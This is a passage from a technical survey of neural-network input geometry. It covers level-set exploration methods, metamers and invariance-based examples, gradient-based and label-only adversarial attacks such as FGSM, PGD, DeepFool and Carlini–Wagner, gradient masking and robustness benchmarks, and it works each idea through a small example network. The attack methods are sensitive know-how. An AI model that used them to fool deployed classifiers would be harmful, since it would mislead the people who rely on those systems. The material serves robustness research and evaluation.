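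Line 3 takes most of the running time, which grows with the cube of the number of input features, so doubling the features makes each step take about eight times as long. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the cube of that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. Much of this computation is avoidable, because JJᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀJ but only one row per output, and one can get a null direction by taking a random vector and subtracting the part that lies in the span of J's rows.

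### What the theory proves and what a finite step loses

The theory assumes smooth layers and weight matrices of full rank, so that no layer discards more dimensions than its shape requires. Under these assumptions, the inputs reachable from a starting point along null directions form a smooth surface. They all give the same output and make up one connected part of a level set. The level set may have other parts, which no such path can reach.

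Benfenati and colleagues apply this to transformers because, they argue, the modules are smooth. But their definition of a smooth layer also requires an activation function with a smooth inverse. GELU, which is common in transformers, has no inverse because it first falls and then rises, and its derivative is zero at about −0.75. When a unit's input equals that value, J can lose rank and the number of null directions can change. Such cases should be rare, so the theory probably still describes most of the input space, but the theorem does not strictly cover transformers that use GELU.

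A larger problem is that the theorem concerns continuous curves, while the algorithm takes straight steps. For example, the level sets of the function x²/2 + y are parabolas. At (0, 0) the null direction is (1, 0), and a step of length δ lands on (δ, 0), where the function equals δ²/2 instead of 0. Halving the step quarters this error but doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance, so the total error roughly halves.

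*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* shows the effect of step size on a small sigmoid network whose level sets should be circles. With 1.5 million steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁶, the output stayed at 0.154072 along the whole curve. With 150 steps of size 0.05, the curve soon left the circle.

### Following the level set from p

The gradient of f at p is (−1, 0), so g has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1, with direction (1, 0), and 0, with direction (0, 1). The default SiMEC step is 1/√1 = 1. A step of that length along (0, 1) leads to (0.5, 1.75), where f = 2 − 0.5 − 4·0.75 = −1.5, so the label changes even though SiMEC is meant to preserve the output.

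The step would be even longer if the network's outputs were probabilities. Applying a softmax to the two logits gives A a probability of about 0.82 at p, and λmax falls to about 0.044. The default step becomes 4.7, longer than either side of the box.

Smaller steps help, but they don't remove the error. This is what happens with steps of 0.1, always taking the sign that continues forward:

| Step | Input | f |
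|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.75) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.85) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.95) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.05) | 1.3 |
| 4 | (0.403, 1.074) | 1.3 |
| 9 | (−0.082, 1.196) | 1.22 |

The third step crosses x₂ = 1, where the second unit switches on. The gradient there is (−1, −4), and the program correctly turns to the new null direction, (−4, 1)/√17. But it now follows the level set f = 1.3, because the algorithm has no step that returns f to 1.5. The ninth step crosses x₁ = 0 and f drops again. One correction along the gradient after the third step would have moved the input to about (0.488, 1.003), where f is 1.5.

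The papers on SiMEC suggest monitoring the "energy" of the path, which adds up vᵀgv along it and is zero for a perfect null curve. This can miss a change in output if the program evaluates g only at the start of each step. There v is null by construction, so the energy of the default step from p is 0 even though f fell by 3. Running the network on each new input and comparing the output with the original is safer.

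Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, adapt SiMEC to ReLU networks by stopping it when any entry of g jumps by more than a threshold. Between the second and third steps above, one entry jumps from 0 to 16. The program would stop there, and every input it had accepted would have f = 1.5. They justify this rule by arguing that a class of equivalent inputs never leaves its activation region. That is true if "equivalent" means having the same values throughout a hidden ReLU layer, because those values show which units are on, but not if it means only having the same final output. The inputs (0.5, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.1) lie in different activation regions, yet f = 1.5 at both and all along the level set between them, so the rule prevents drift but traces only part of the level set.

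The full level set through p has two separate parts. The part containing p runs from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0, 1.125) and on to (−1, 1.125). The other runs from (−1, 2.875) through (0, 2.875) to (0.5, 3). Every path from p to this second part passes through inputs with other values of f, so even a perfect version of SiMEC would not reach it.

Inputs can also be hard to reach when the search is limited to a permitted range. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* combines SiMEC and SiMExp to fill in the region where a two-input classifier gives one class a probability above 90%. The program left a gap because the level curves there met its path only outside the permitted range. Extending the search beyond that range filled the gap.

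Both algorithms fail if the path from p enters the region where f = 2. The gradient there is zero, so every direction is null and the default step size requires division by zero. SiMExp works better at p itself, where a step of 2 along (1, 0) leads to (2.5, 0.75), which has f = −0.5 and label B.

### SiMEC on digits and text

With 774 null directions, a program cannot explore them all. Benfenati and Marta calculate that branching in every direction would produce about 10²³²⁹ images after ten rounds, so they take a random walk that adds one image per step. Such a walk samples the level set but covers very little of it. After 1,000 steps of equal length in random directions, it is typically only about 32 step lengths from its start.

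They tested the random walk on a convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With a step parameter of 10⁻⁴, an image of a zero kept its probability of 99.78114% after 1,000 steps. SiMExp gradually turned a four into an image that the network classified as a nine with a probability of about 70%. In both cases, they checked the result by running the network on the final image.

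Benfenati and colleagues next studied transformers, which first convert image patches or pieces of words (tokens) into lists of numbers called embeddings. SiMEC changes the embeddings, and a decoder turns the result back into an image or a sentence. Running 1,000 steps took about 339 seconds per image on a small four-layer MNIST transformer, and 7,089 seconds (almost two hours) per sentence on BERT, a much larger model for language.

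For comparison, the team wrote a program that perturbed images at random and checked whether the label stayed the same. It produced up to 36,000 images in 339 seconds, but only about 19 per run remained after the team removed those of nearly uniform colour. All 1,000 SiMEC images passed this filter. However, the team designed the baseline itself, and the filter is weak. An image of pure noise varies enough in colour to pass, so passing is little evidence that an image is informative.

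The guarantee that the classifier's output stays the same also does not extend to the decoded results. Before decoding, the program caps the embeddings to the range found in real inputs. For text, it then replaces words with the nearest candidates from a vocabulary. Either step can move the input off the level set. When the team ran the classifiers on the decoded results, some SiMEC outputs had changed label. In the hate-speech experiment, which used eight sentences, the probability of the original label still tended to stay higher under SiMEC than under SiMExp, but this tendency is a much weaker result than an unchanged output.

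The eigenvalues can also serve as importance scores, since a token whose embedding has a large eigenvalue can change the output quickly. On a dataset where people had marked the words that made a sentence hateful or offensive, these scores had an average similarity to the human labels of 0.707, compared with 0.700 for a rival method called Relevancy and 0.583 for Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights. The lead over Attention Rollout is probably real, but the result doesn't establish that the method is better than Relevancy, although Benfenati and colleagues conclude that their method is more effective. The standard deviations were around 0.3, so even if all 1,924 test sentences went into each average, its standard error would be about 0.007, the same size as the lead over Relevancy.

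### Walking toward a chosen image

A random walk along null directions mostly adds noise. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, instead pick a target, such as a photograph of a dog, and walk toward it from a photograph of a goose while keeping the network confident that it is looking at a goose. Each step of their Level Set Traversal algorithm works as follows:

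1. Compute the difference between the target image and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is low when the network is confident in the source label.
3. Subtract from the difference its component along the gradient, and move a fraction of the way along what remains.
4. Add a small correction that lowers the loss, to make up for confidence lost through curvature.
5. Stop if confidence in the source label has fallen too far below its original value.

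This needs one gradient per step and no eigenvectors, and line 4 makes the kind of correction that SiMEC lacks. It also preserves less than SiMEC does, because only the confidence in the source label has to stay high and the probabilities of the other classes can change.

The method gets stuck when there are only two inputs. From p, the difference to the target (2.5, 0.5), which has label B, is (2, −0.25). The gradient of f is horizontal, so subtracting the component along it leaves only (0, −0.25), and the walk ends at (0.5, 0.5), still a distance of 2 from the target. For a photograph with 150,528 values, each step also rules out one direction, but the method can still move in the other 150,527.

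Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five target images each. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the largest difference in any pixel value between a final image and its target averaged 0.046, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's confidence in the source label averaged 0.96 along straight lines from the source to the final image. In one example, the network classified the final image as a goose, although it looks like the dog in the target photograph.

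The final image is also an adversarial example, because it is a slightly altered dog that the network labels as a goose. Along the straight line from an ordinary adversarial example to a real photograph of the class the network assigns it, confidence in that class typically fell to almost zero. The new finding is that Level Set Traversal found adversarial examples without this drop. This agrees with earlier evidence that label regions in trained networks are connected, and it shows how far a region can extend toward images of other things. The team checked the paths only at sampled points, which can miss a brief dip in confidence.

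### Solving for an input from scratch

One can also choose an output and solve for an input that produces it, without starting from a real example. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The first starts from a random image and applies a root-finding algorithm, which repeatedly uses the Jacobian to estimate how to change the input to get the desired output.

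On the example network, this method can reach the part of the level set that SiMEC cannot. Suppose the random start is (−0.5, 2.6), where f = 0.4 and the gradient is (0, 4). To raise f by 1.1, the algorithm increases x₂ by 1.1/4 = 0.275. The new input is (−0.5, 2.875), where f is exactly 1.5. Other starting points lead to other solutions, but however many we use, we cannot prove that the search has found every part.

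The second method works backwards through the layers. It converts the desired probabilities into logits, inverts each activation function and solves each layer's linear equations. The equations usually have many solutions when a layer has more inputs than outputs. For example, if a layer computes x₁ + x₂ and the desired value is 3, the smallest solution is (1.5, 1.5), and adding any multiple of the null direction (1, −1) gives another. The method adds a random null vector at every layer, so each run can produce a different image. It cannot handle ReLU, which has no inverse.

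Both methods end by running the network on the result and report an error if the output is wrong, so each returned image has been checked. The backward method's program discards small singular values to keep the calculation stable and draws only a finite number of random vectors, so Pattichis and colleagues go too far when they say the method generates every possible solution.

They tried the methods on MNIST classifiers, including a transformer with 99.8% accuracy. Every image they show gets a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit, yet almost all look like random noise. Only the single-layer network produced images that somewhat resembled digits. High accuracy on real digits evidently does little to restrict what else a network will label as a digit.

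### Metamers

The methods so far look for inputs that give the same output. A stricter requirement is that the inputs also produce the same activations inside the network. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent. To make a model metamer, a program starts from an arbitrary input and adjusts it until the activations in a chosen layer match those of a reference input. If the match is exact, all later layers receive the same values, so the output is also the same.

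At p, the hidden units output (0.5, 0, 0). The inputs that produce these values are those with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ at most 1. The input (0, 1.125) is on the same level set, but its hidden units output (0, 0.125, 0), so it is not a metamer of p at that layer.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) had people classify metamers from more than a dozen vision networks into 16 categories. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could still make some sense of metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, narrowed the gap more than anything else the team tried, but did not close it.

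One possible reason is that each network is insensitive to different changes in the input. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that people recognise a model's metamers more easily when other models do too. Optimising one image to match several networks at once also made it more recognisable. A second network can serve as a quick first check, but only human judgments can settle a claim about human perception.

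In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) used gradient descent to change one photograph until its final embedding in a large image model was close to that of another. The model turns 150,528 pixel values into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The changes were too small to notice, yet a classifier that used the embeddings put the changed photograph in the same class as the other one. The embedding changed about 10,000 times faster along the directions that gradient descent followed than along random null directions. Because the matches are not exact, the images lie near a common level set of the embedding but may not lie on it.

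### When the label stays but the object changes

A classifier has to ignore some differences, such as the exact position of a digit. It is excessively invariant if it also ignores differences that change which object a person sees. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the object changes but the network's response stays the same. The paper used networks that can be run in reverse to show that the class-specific content of almost any image can be changed without changing the logits.

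Training a network to resist small changes can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. The evidence from Level Set Traversal is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured average confidence in the source label across triangles between a source photograph and two final images. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for a vision transformer.

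*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* explains why defending a network against small changes can cause errors. Suppose a small change to some strokes turns a 3 into an 8 for human readers, and the new image is within the distance the defence covers. A network that keeps the label 3 throughout that distance will misclassify the 8.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrated this on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ distance of 0.4, meaning that for 87% of test images the network gave the right label and had a certificate that the label would not change within that distance. On images that an automated attack had altered within the same distance, the network's labels matched those of human labellers only 60% of the time. On images that people had altered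 by hand, they matched 12% of the time, which is about chance for ten digits. These results are consistent with the certificates, which guarantee only that the network's label stays the same. Running the network can confirm that its label is unchanged in an invariance-based example, but confirming that the object has changed requires human labellers.

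## Adversarial attacks: searching for one input that changes the label

An adversarial attack starts from one input and searches for another that shows the same object but gets a different label from the network. This is the opposite of an invariance-based example. The search does not map the regions between the two inputs.

### Two ways to pose the search

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) defined the problem as finding the smallest change, in L2 distance, that gives an image a chosen label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the paper instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label.

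Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort gradient-based attacks into two families by the problem they solve. Write δ for the change to the input x, and ‖δ‖ for its size:

- **Fixed limit:** maximise the loss L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- **Minimum distance:** minimise ‖δ‖ subject to x + δ having a wrong label.

The loss L is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

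A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every change within the limit ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Attacks therefore rely on local search, mostly by following gradients.

### Gradient steps within a fixed limit

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as linear around x. If its gradient is g, a change δ raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. When no feature may change by more than ε, the best choice is to push each one the full distance in the direction that raises the loss:

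x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, it finds the worst change in the L∞ box.

Small changes to many features can add up to a large effect. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each value by 1/255 in the direction that increases the sum raises it by 5.9. Shifting each value up or down at random by the same amount typically changes the sum by about 0.015, so a network that withstands random noise may still be easy to attack.

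Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Their FGSM attack, with ε = 0.25, made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed a network's exact linear pieces along straight lines and found that an input and its FGSM example lie in different pieces. The network was also less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This refutes the strict form of the explanation, but a looser form may still hold, since a function made of many short linear pieces can rise at a fairly steady rate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an input and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

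Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any feature that has left the box back to the nearest allowed value. (The steps climb the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

On the example network, the cross-entropy at p = (0.5, 0.75) has gradient (0.18, 0). FGSM with an L∞ limit of 0.7 moves to (1.2, 0.75), where f = 0.8 and the label is still A. PGD from p ends at the same point, because the second unit is off as long as x₂ ≤ 1, so the gradient has no vertical part and x₂ never changes. But the corner (1.2, 1.45) of the allowed box has f = −1 and label B, and the region with label B comes as close to p as an L∞ distance of 0.5, at (1, 1.25). *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) gives the general condition that a continuous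 version of PGD stops where the gradient is zero or points straight out of the allowed set, as it does at (1.2, 0.75).

The standard remedy is to start from random points in the box, which here runs from −0.2 to 1.2 in x₁ and from 0.05 to 1.45 in x₂. The result depends on where PGD starts:

- If x₂ ≤ 1, it never moves vertically and fails.
- If x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ 0, it climbs to x₂ = 1.45, but x₁ stays put because the first unit is off. It fails with f = 0.2.
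- If x₂ > 1 and x₁ > 0, both features rise and it reaches (1.2, 1.45).

A uniformly random start therefore succeeds with probability (0.45/1.4) × (1.2/1.4), or about 0.28. At least one of ten starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 0.96. Random guessing without gradient steps would find an input with label B only 6% of the time.

The search may be more reliable on trained networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This makes an input with a much higher loss elsewhere in the box less likely but doesn't rule it out. If each start had a one-in-a-million chance of finding such an input, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time.

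### Gradient steps toward the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, tackled the minimum-distance problem by pretending that the network is linear, solving that easier problem exactly, and repeating from the new point. With two classes, each step is

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

which leads straight to the nearest point where the linear approximation of f is zero. With more classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class k as the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, and steps toward the closest. It stops when the label changes, and the paper multiplies the total change by 1.02 to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

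At p the gradient of f is (−1, 0), so the first step is (1.5, 0). This step lands on (2, 0.75), where f = 0 and the label is B, so DeepFool stops there, at a distance of 1.5 from p. But the nearest boundary point is (0.647, 1.338), on the slanted segment where 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ = 0, at a distance of 2.5/√17 ≈ 0.606. The linear formula was exact along DeepFool's path, because the path never left p's activation region. DeepFool missed the closer point because the gradient at p does not reflect the second unit, which switches on just above p.

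Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest change. On one MNIST network, it still found much smaller changes than FGSM, averaging 20% of the image's L2 length compared with 100% for FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner combined distance and label in one objective. For a target class t with logit Z_t, they minimise

‖δ‖² + c · max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, 0)

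The second term is a penalty that falls to zero once t has the highest logit. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they write it as ½(tanh w + 1) and run gradient descent on w. They use binary search to look for the smallest c that produces the target label.

They compared seven penalties, and cross-entropy, the most common choice at the time, did worst. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but ½ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image was about a million times too large near the boundary, where the penalty outweighed the distance term and the search overshot. The logit penalty avoids this problem because its gradient changes much less between the two points.

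This attack also fails to find the nearest point when it starts from p. The penalty is f, whose gradient is horizontal, so the search settles at x₁ = 0.5 + c/2 and reaches the boundary only when c = 3, at DeepFool's point (2, 0.75). If it starts with x₁ > 0 and x₂ slightly above 1, it settles at the nearest point once c reaches 5/17 (about 0.29). Carlini and Wagner recommend several random starts for this reason.

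An attack can also limit the number of features it changes, called the L0 distance, instead of how far they move. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that in a network with m classes, changing about m features is typically enough to reach any other label. They take an input y with the desired label and move in small steps along the line from x to y. At each step they adjust the same m or so features of x until its logits match those of the point on the line. This means solving one equation per logit, which is usually possible with about as many adjustable features as logits. The final input has the logits of y but differs from x in only those features. In their MNIST experiments, changing the same 11 pixels was enough to turn one digit's label into any other. The argument allows pixel values outside their permitted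 range, so it doesn't show that valid images exist this close.

### Searching with labels alone

Someone who can only submit inputs and read the labels has no gradient, but can still find the boundary by repeatedly halving the segment between two inputs with different labels. For example, the search can start with p and the input (0.5, 1.75), which has label B. The midpoint (0.5, 1.25) has label A, and the next one, (0.5, 1.5), has label B. Further halving converges to (0.5, 1.375), at a distance of 0.625 from p. This point is much closer to p than the one DeepFool finds, although the result depends on choosing a good line to search along.

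A full attack tries many directions and keeps the shortest distance, which takes many queries when there are thousands of features. Label-only attacks are usually weaker than gradient attacks on real classifiers. Croce and colleagues report that RayS, a leading label-only attack by Chen and Gu, tended to overestimate robust accuracy. An attacker can also train a substitute network on the labels the target returns, attack the substitute with gradients, and try the resulting examples on the target. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and one query shows whether a given example did.

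### What a success proves and a failure does not

The table lists the searches on the example network. If a search ends at an input with label B, the distance from p to that input is an upper bound on the distance from p to the boundary.

| Search | Final input | f | Label | Bound on L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD from p, limit 0.7 | (1.2, 0.75) | 0.8 | A | none |
| PGD from a start with x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 1 | (1.2, 1.45) | −1 | B | 0.990 |
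| DeepFool | (2, 0.75) | 0 | B | 1.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner from p | (2, 0.75) | 0 | B | 1.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner from a better start | (0.647, 1.338) | 0 | B | 0.606 |
| Halving along a vertical line | (0.5, 1.375) | 0 | B | 0.625 |

Each input with label B proves that the label can be changed, and running the network once on that input confirms its label. This check should use the input in its final form. Image files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, and Carlini and Wagner found changes so small that rounding to these levels could undo them. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still had the target label.

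The search in the first row failed even though the box contains label B, so a failed search does not prove that every input in the box has the same label. For a whole test set, robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A better attack can lower this bound but not raise it. A lower bound requires a certificate that no attack within the limit can succeed.

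The witnesses also change different features. DeepFool changes only x₁, the vertical search changes only x₂, and PGD changes both. So the input an attack returns depends on the algorithm as well as the network. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five attacks, if any, had altered an image. Given both the altered image and the change made to it, the classifier was right 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

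### Gradient masking

A change to a network can make gradient attacks fail without making the network more robust. For example, multiplying f by 100 leaves every label and the boundary unchanged, but it lowers the probability of B at p from 0.18 to about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero as well, so FGSM and PGD do not move p. DeepFool still finds (2, 0.75), because the factor of 100 cancels out of its formula.

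This is gradient masking, in which the gradients give an attack no useful direction although inputs with other labels are close by. Defensive distillation had a similar effect. It trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, then removes the division after training. The logits are then about T times too large for the ordinary softmax, so the gradients of the probabilities nearly vanish. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which work on the logits, succeeded on 100% of the images tested. Floating-point errors in attack gradients remain a concern, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses a loss function designed to reduce them.

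Some other defences masked gradients by rounding the inputs to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Others added randomness, which makes the gradient noisy, or ran an optimisation loop inside the network, so that the gradient takes a great deal of computation. Attackers responded with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. For example, an attacker can replace a rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients, or average the gradient over many random runs. According to Croce and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues used new adaptive attacks to break many defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

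One warning sign is a gradient attack that does worse than an attack without gradients, because the extra information should let it do at least as well unless the gradients are misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens models for this discrepancy before the main evaluation. The example network shows it at p, where halving along a vertical line, which uses no gradients, gives 0.625 and DeepFool, which uses them, gives 1.5. No one designed this network as a defence, so the discrepancy shows only that a gradient is a poor guide.

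### AutoAttack and shared benchmarks

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their results are hard to compare. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It runs them in order, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, so that multiplying all the logits by 100 changes nothing.
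3. A targeted version of the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB as an improvement on DeepFool. FAB can restart from random points near the original input, at half the distance of the best adversarial example found so far.

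RobustBench is a public leaderboard that evaluates networks with AutoAttack. It excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or internal optimisation loops, because Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that evaluates them reliably. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and its result appears beside AutoAttack's.

In early 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Bunzel (2026) analysed a list of 98 such models in *VanillaBench*. The newest dates from 2024, and the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On average, the robust models are 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

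In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested how much such figures depend on AutoAttack. They combined several minimum-distance attacks, choosing the mix on 17 robust models and testing it on 13 others. At the standard L∞ limits, the mix gave robust accuracies averaging 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger. At the standard L2 limits, the mix's accuracies averaged 1.5 points lower. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new mix. The L∞ scores therefore seem close to the lowest that current gradient attacks can reach, while some L2 scores are clearly too high.

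Choosing a single limit can also mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. They prefer to plot robust accuracy against every limit, which minimum-distance attacks make possible in a single run. Rankings also varied with the distance measure, and the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first for L∞ distance was in the bottom half for L1 and L2.

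Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. They scored each implementation by how close its distances came to the smallest that any attack found for the same input. For L2 distance on CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 92.9% and one DeepFool implementation scored 40.6%, though DeepFool stopped much sooner and took less than a tenth of the time. AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% for L1 distance with its original code but about 26% in another library, whose default of five restarts used up the allowed passes. When an attack fails, the cause may therefore be a setting or a bug rather than a robust network.

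A high score means only that an attack did well compared with the others in the pool. If every search in the pool started at p and followed the gradient there, the best distance would be 1.5 and DeepFool would look perfect. Scionis and colleagues use the same kind of score. They warn that it cannot fairly evaluate defences that mask gradients, because their pool contains only gradient attacks.

They also suggest rejecting a new defence early if an attack that needs little computation already puts its curve below that of an established one. This saves computing time, but both curves are upper bounds, so a stronger attack could still lower the established defence's curve below the new one's.

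### Whether the true class has changed

Running the network confirms that its label has changed, but an adversarial example must still belong to its original class. Most evaluations assume this instead of checking it. Croce and colleagues use perturbation limits from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same for any change within them. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on adversarial examples as replacing the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

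The assumption that the true label stays the same is safe when the change is tiny. In one case, Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no one could see. The assumption becomes doubtful when the change is larger. Goodfellow and colleagues defend ε = 0.25 on MNIST by noting that people can still read the altered digits, but the experiments on invariance-based examples showed that people often see a different digit at 0.4. No fixed distance separates safe changes from unsafe ones for every image because, as Carlini and Wagner note, no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

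If the limit on changes to the input is too large, an attack can turn a 3 into an 8, and the evaluation then counts the correct answer "8" as an error. This can make measured robust accuracy too low, whereas a weak attack makes it too high. To check whether the true class has changed, researchers have to show the altered images to people who don't know the original labels, or use synthetic data, such as points on spheres, whose true class follows from a formula.

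The example network has invented weights and its inputs depict nothing, so people cannot judge which label is correct. The point (1.2, 1.45) shows that the label changes near p, but neither A nor B is wrong there. Even with real data, a changed label need not be an error, and researchers disagree about when such an input is an attack and when it is a counterfactual explanation.

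## Measuring the decision boundary around real inputs

An attack stops once it has found one input with another label. To learn the boundary's shape, researchers run many searches from the same input and record how far away each crossing is, how sharply the boundary bends there, and which class lies beyond it. This works for networks with too many linear pieces to list, but it describes only the parts of the boundary the searches reach.

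### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any input on the decision boundary a flip point. To find the flip point closest to an input x with label i, they pick another class j and solve

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z_i(x̂) = z_j(x̂) ≥ z_k(x̂) for every other class k,

where z lists the network's outputs. On the datasets they tried, misclassified inputs tended to lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Many of these mistakes had a high softmax probability, so distance can expose doubtful predictions that the probability hides.

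The problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a point that is closer to the input than nearby flip points but is not the closest overall. In the example network, DeepFool stopped at such a point, (2, 0.75). Moving a short way along the boundary from there, in either direction, increases the distance from p. The closest flip point is (0.647, 1.338).

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, ran several optimisation packages on a 12-layer network that tells ships from planes. The packages almost always gave the same result, and some found a closer point for fewer than 5% of images. This is limited evidence that they found the closest point, because the natural starting point for every solver is the image itself. Every solver that follows the gradient from p moves toward (2, 0.75), so they would all return the same wrong answer.

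Flip points can also test the kind of linear distance estimate that DeepFool uses. On the ship and plane images, the estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 close to the boundary and by 20 or more for some images farther away. At p it is too large, 1.5 instead of 0.606, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Moving along the gradient until the label changed gave a much more accurate distance. The crossing was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point, although for 7% of the images the line left the permitted pixel range before the label changed.

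For one image, the closest flip point was 0.178 away, while an attack with an L2 limit of 0.5 ended at a distance of 0.494. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that such attacks underestimate a network's vulnerability. But this attack optimizes the loss within the limit, so it normally ends near the limit. The straight line from the image to the attack's result crossed the boundary much earlier. A minimum-distance attack would have been a fairer comparison.

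### Fifty directions from one image

A closest flip point gives a single direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, asked how many other directions lead to the boundary within a similar distance. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest change δ₁ that makes the network misclassify the image, keeping every pixel within its range.
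2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to δ₁, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50.
3. For various n up to 50, draw 100 random directions from the n-dimensional space that the first n changes span.
4. Locate the boundary along each random direction by binary search.

Each search in the first two steps minimises 1/L + κ‖δ‖, where L is the cross-entropy loss and a binary search sets the weight κ. The team used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet. For each architecture, they compared an existing network trained on ordinary images with one trained adversarially.

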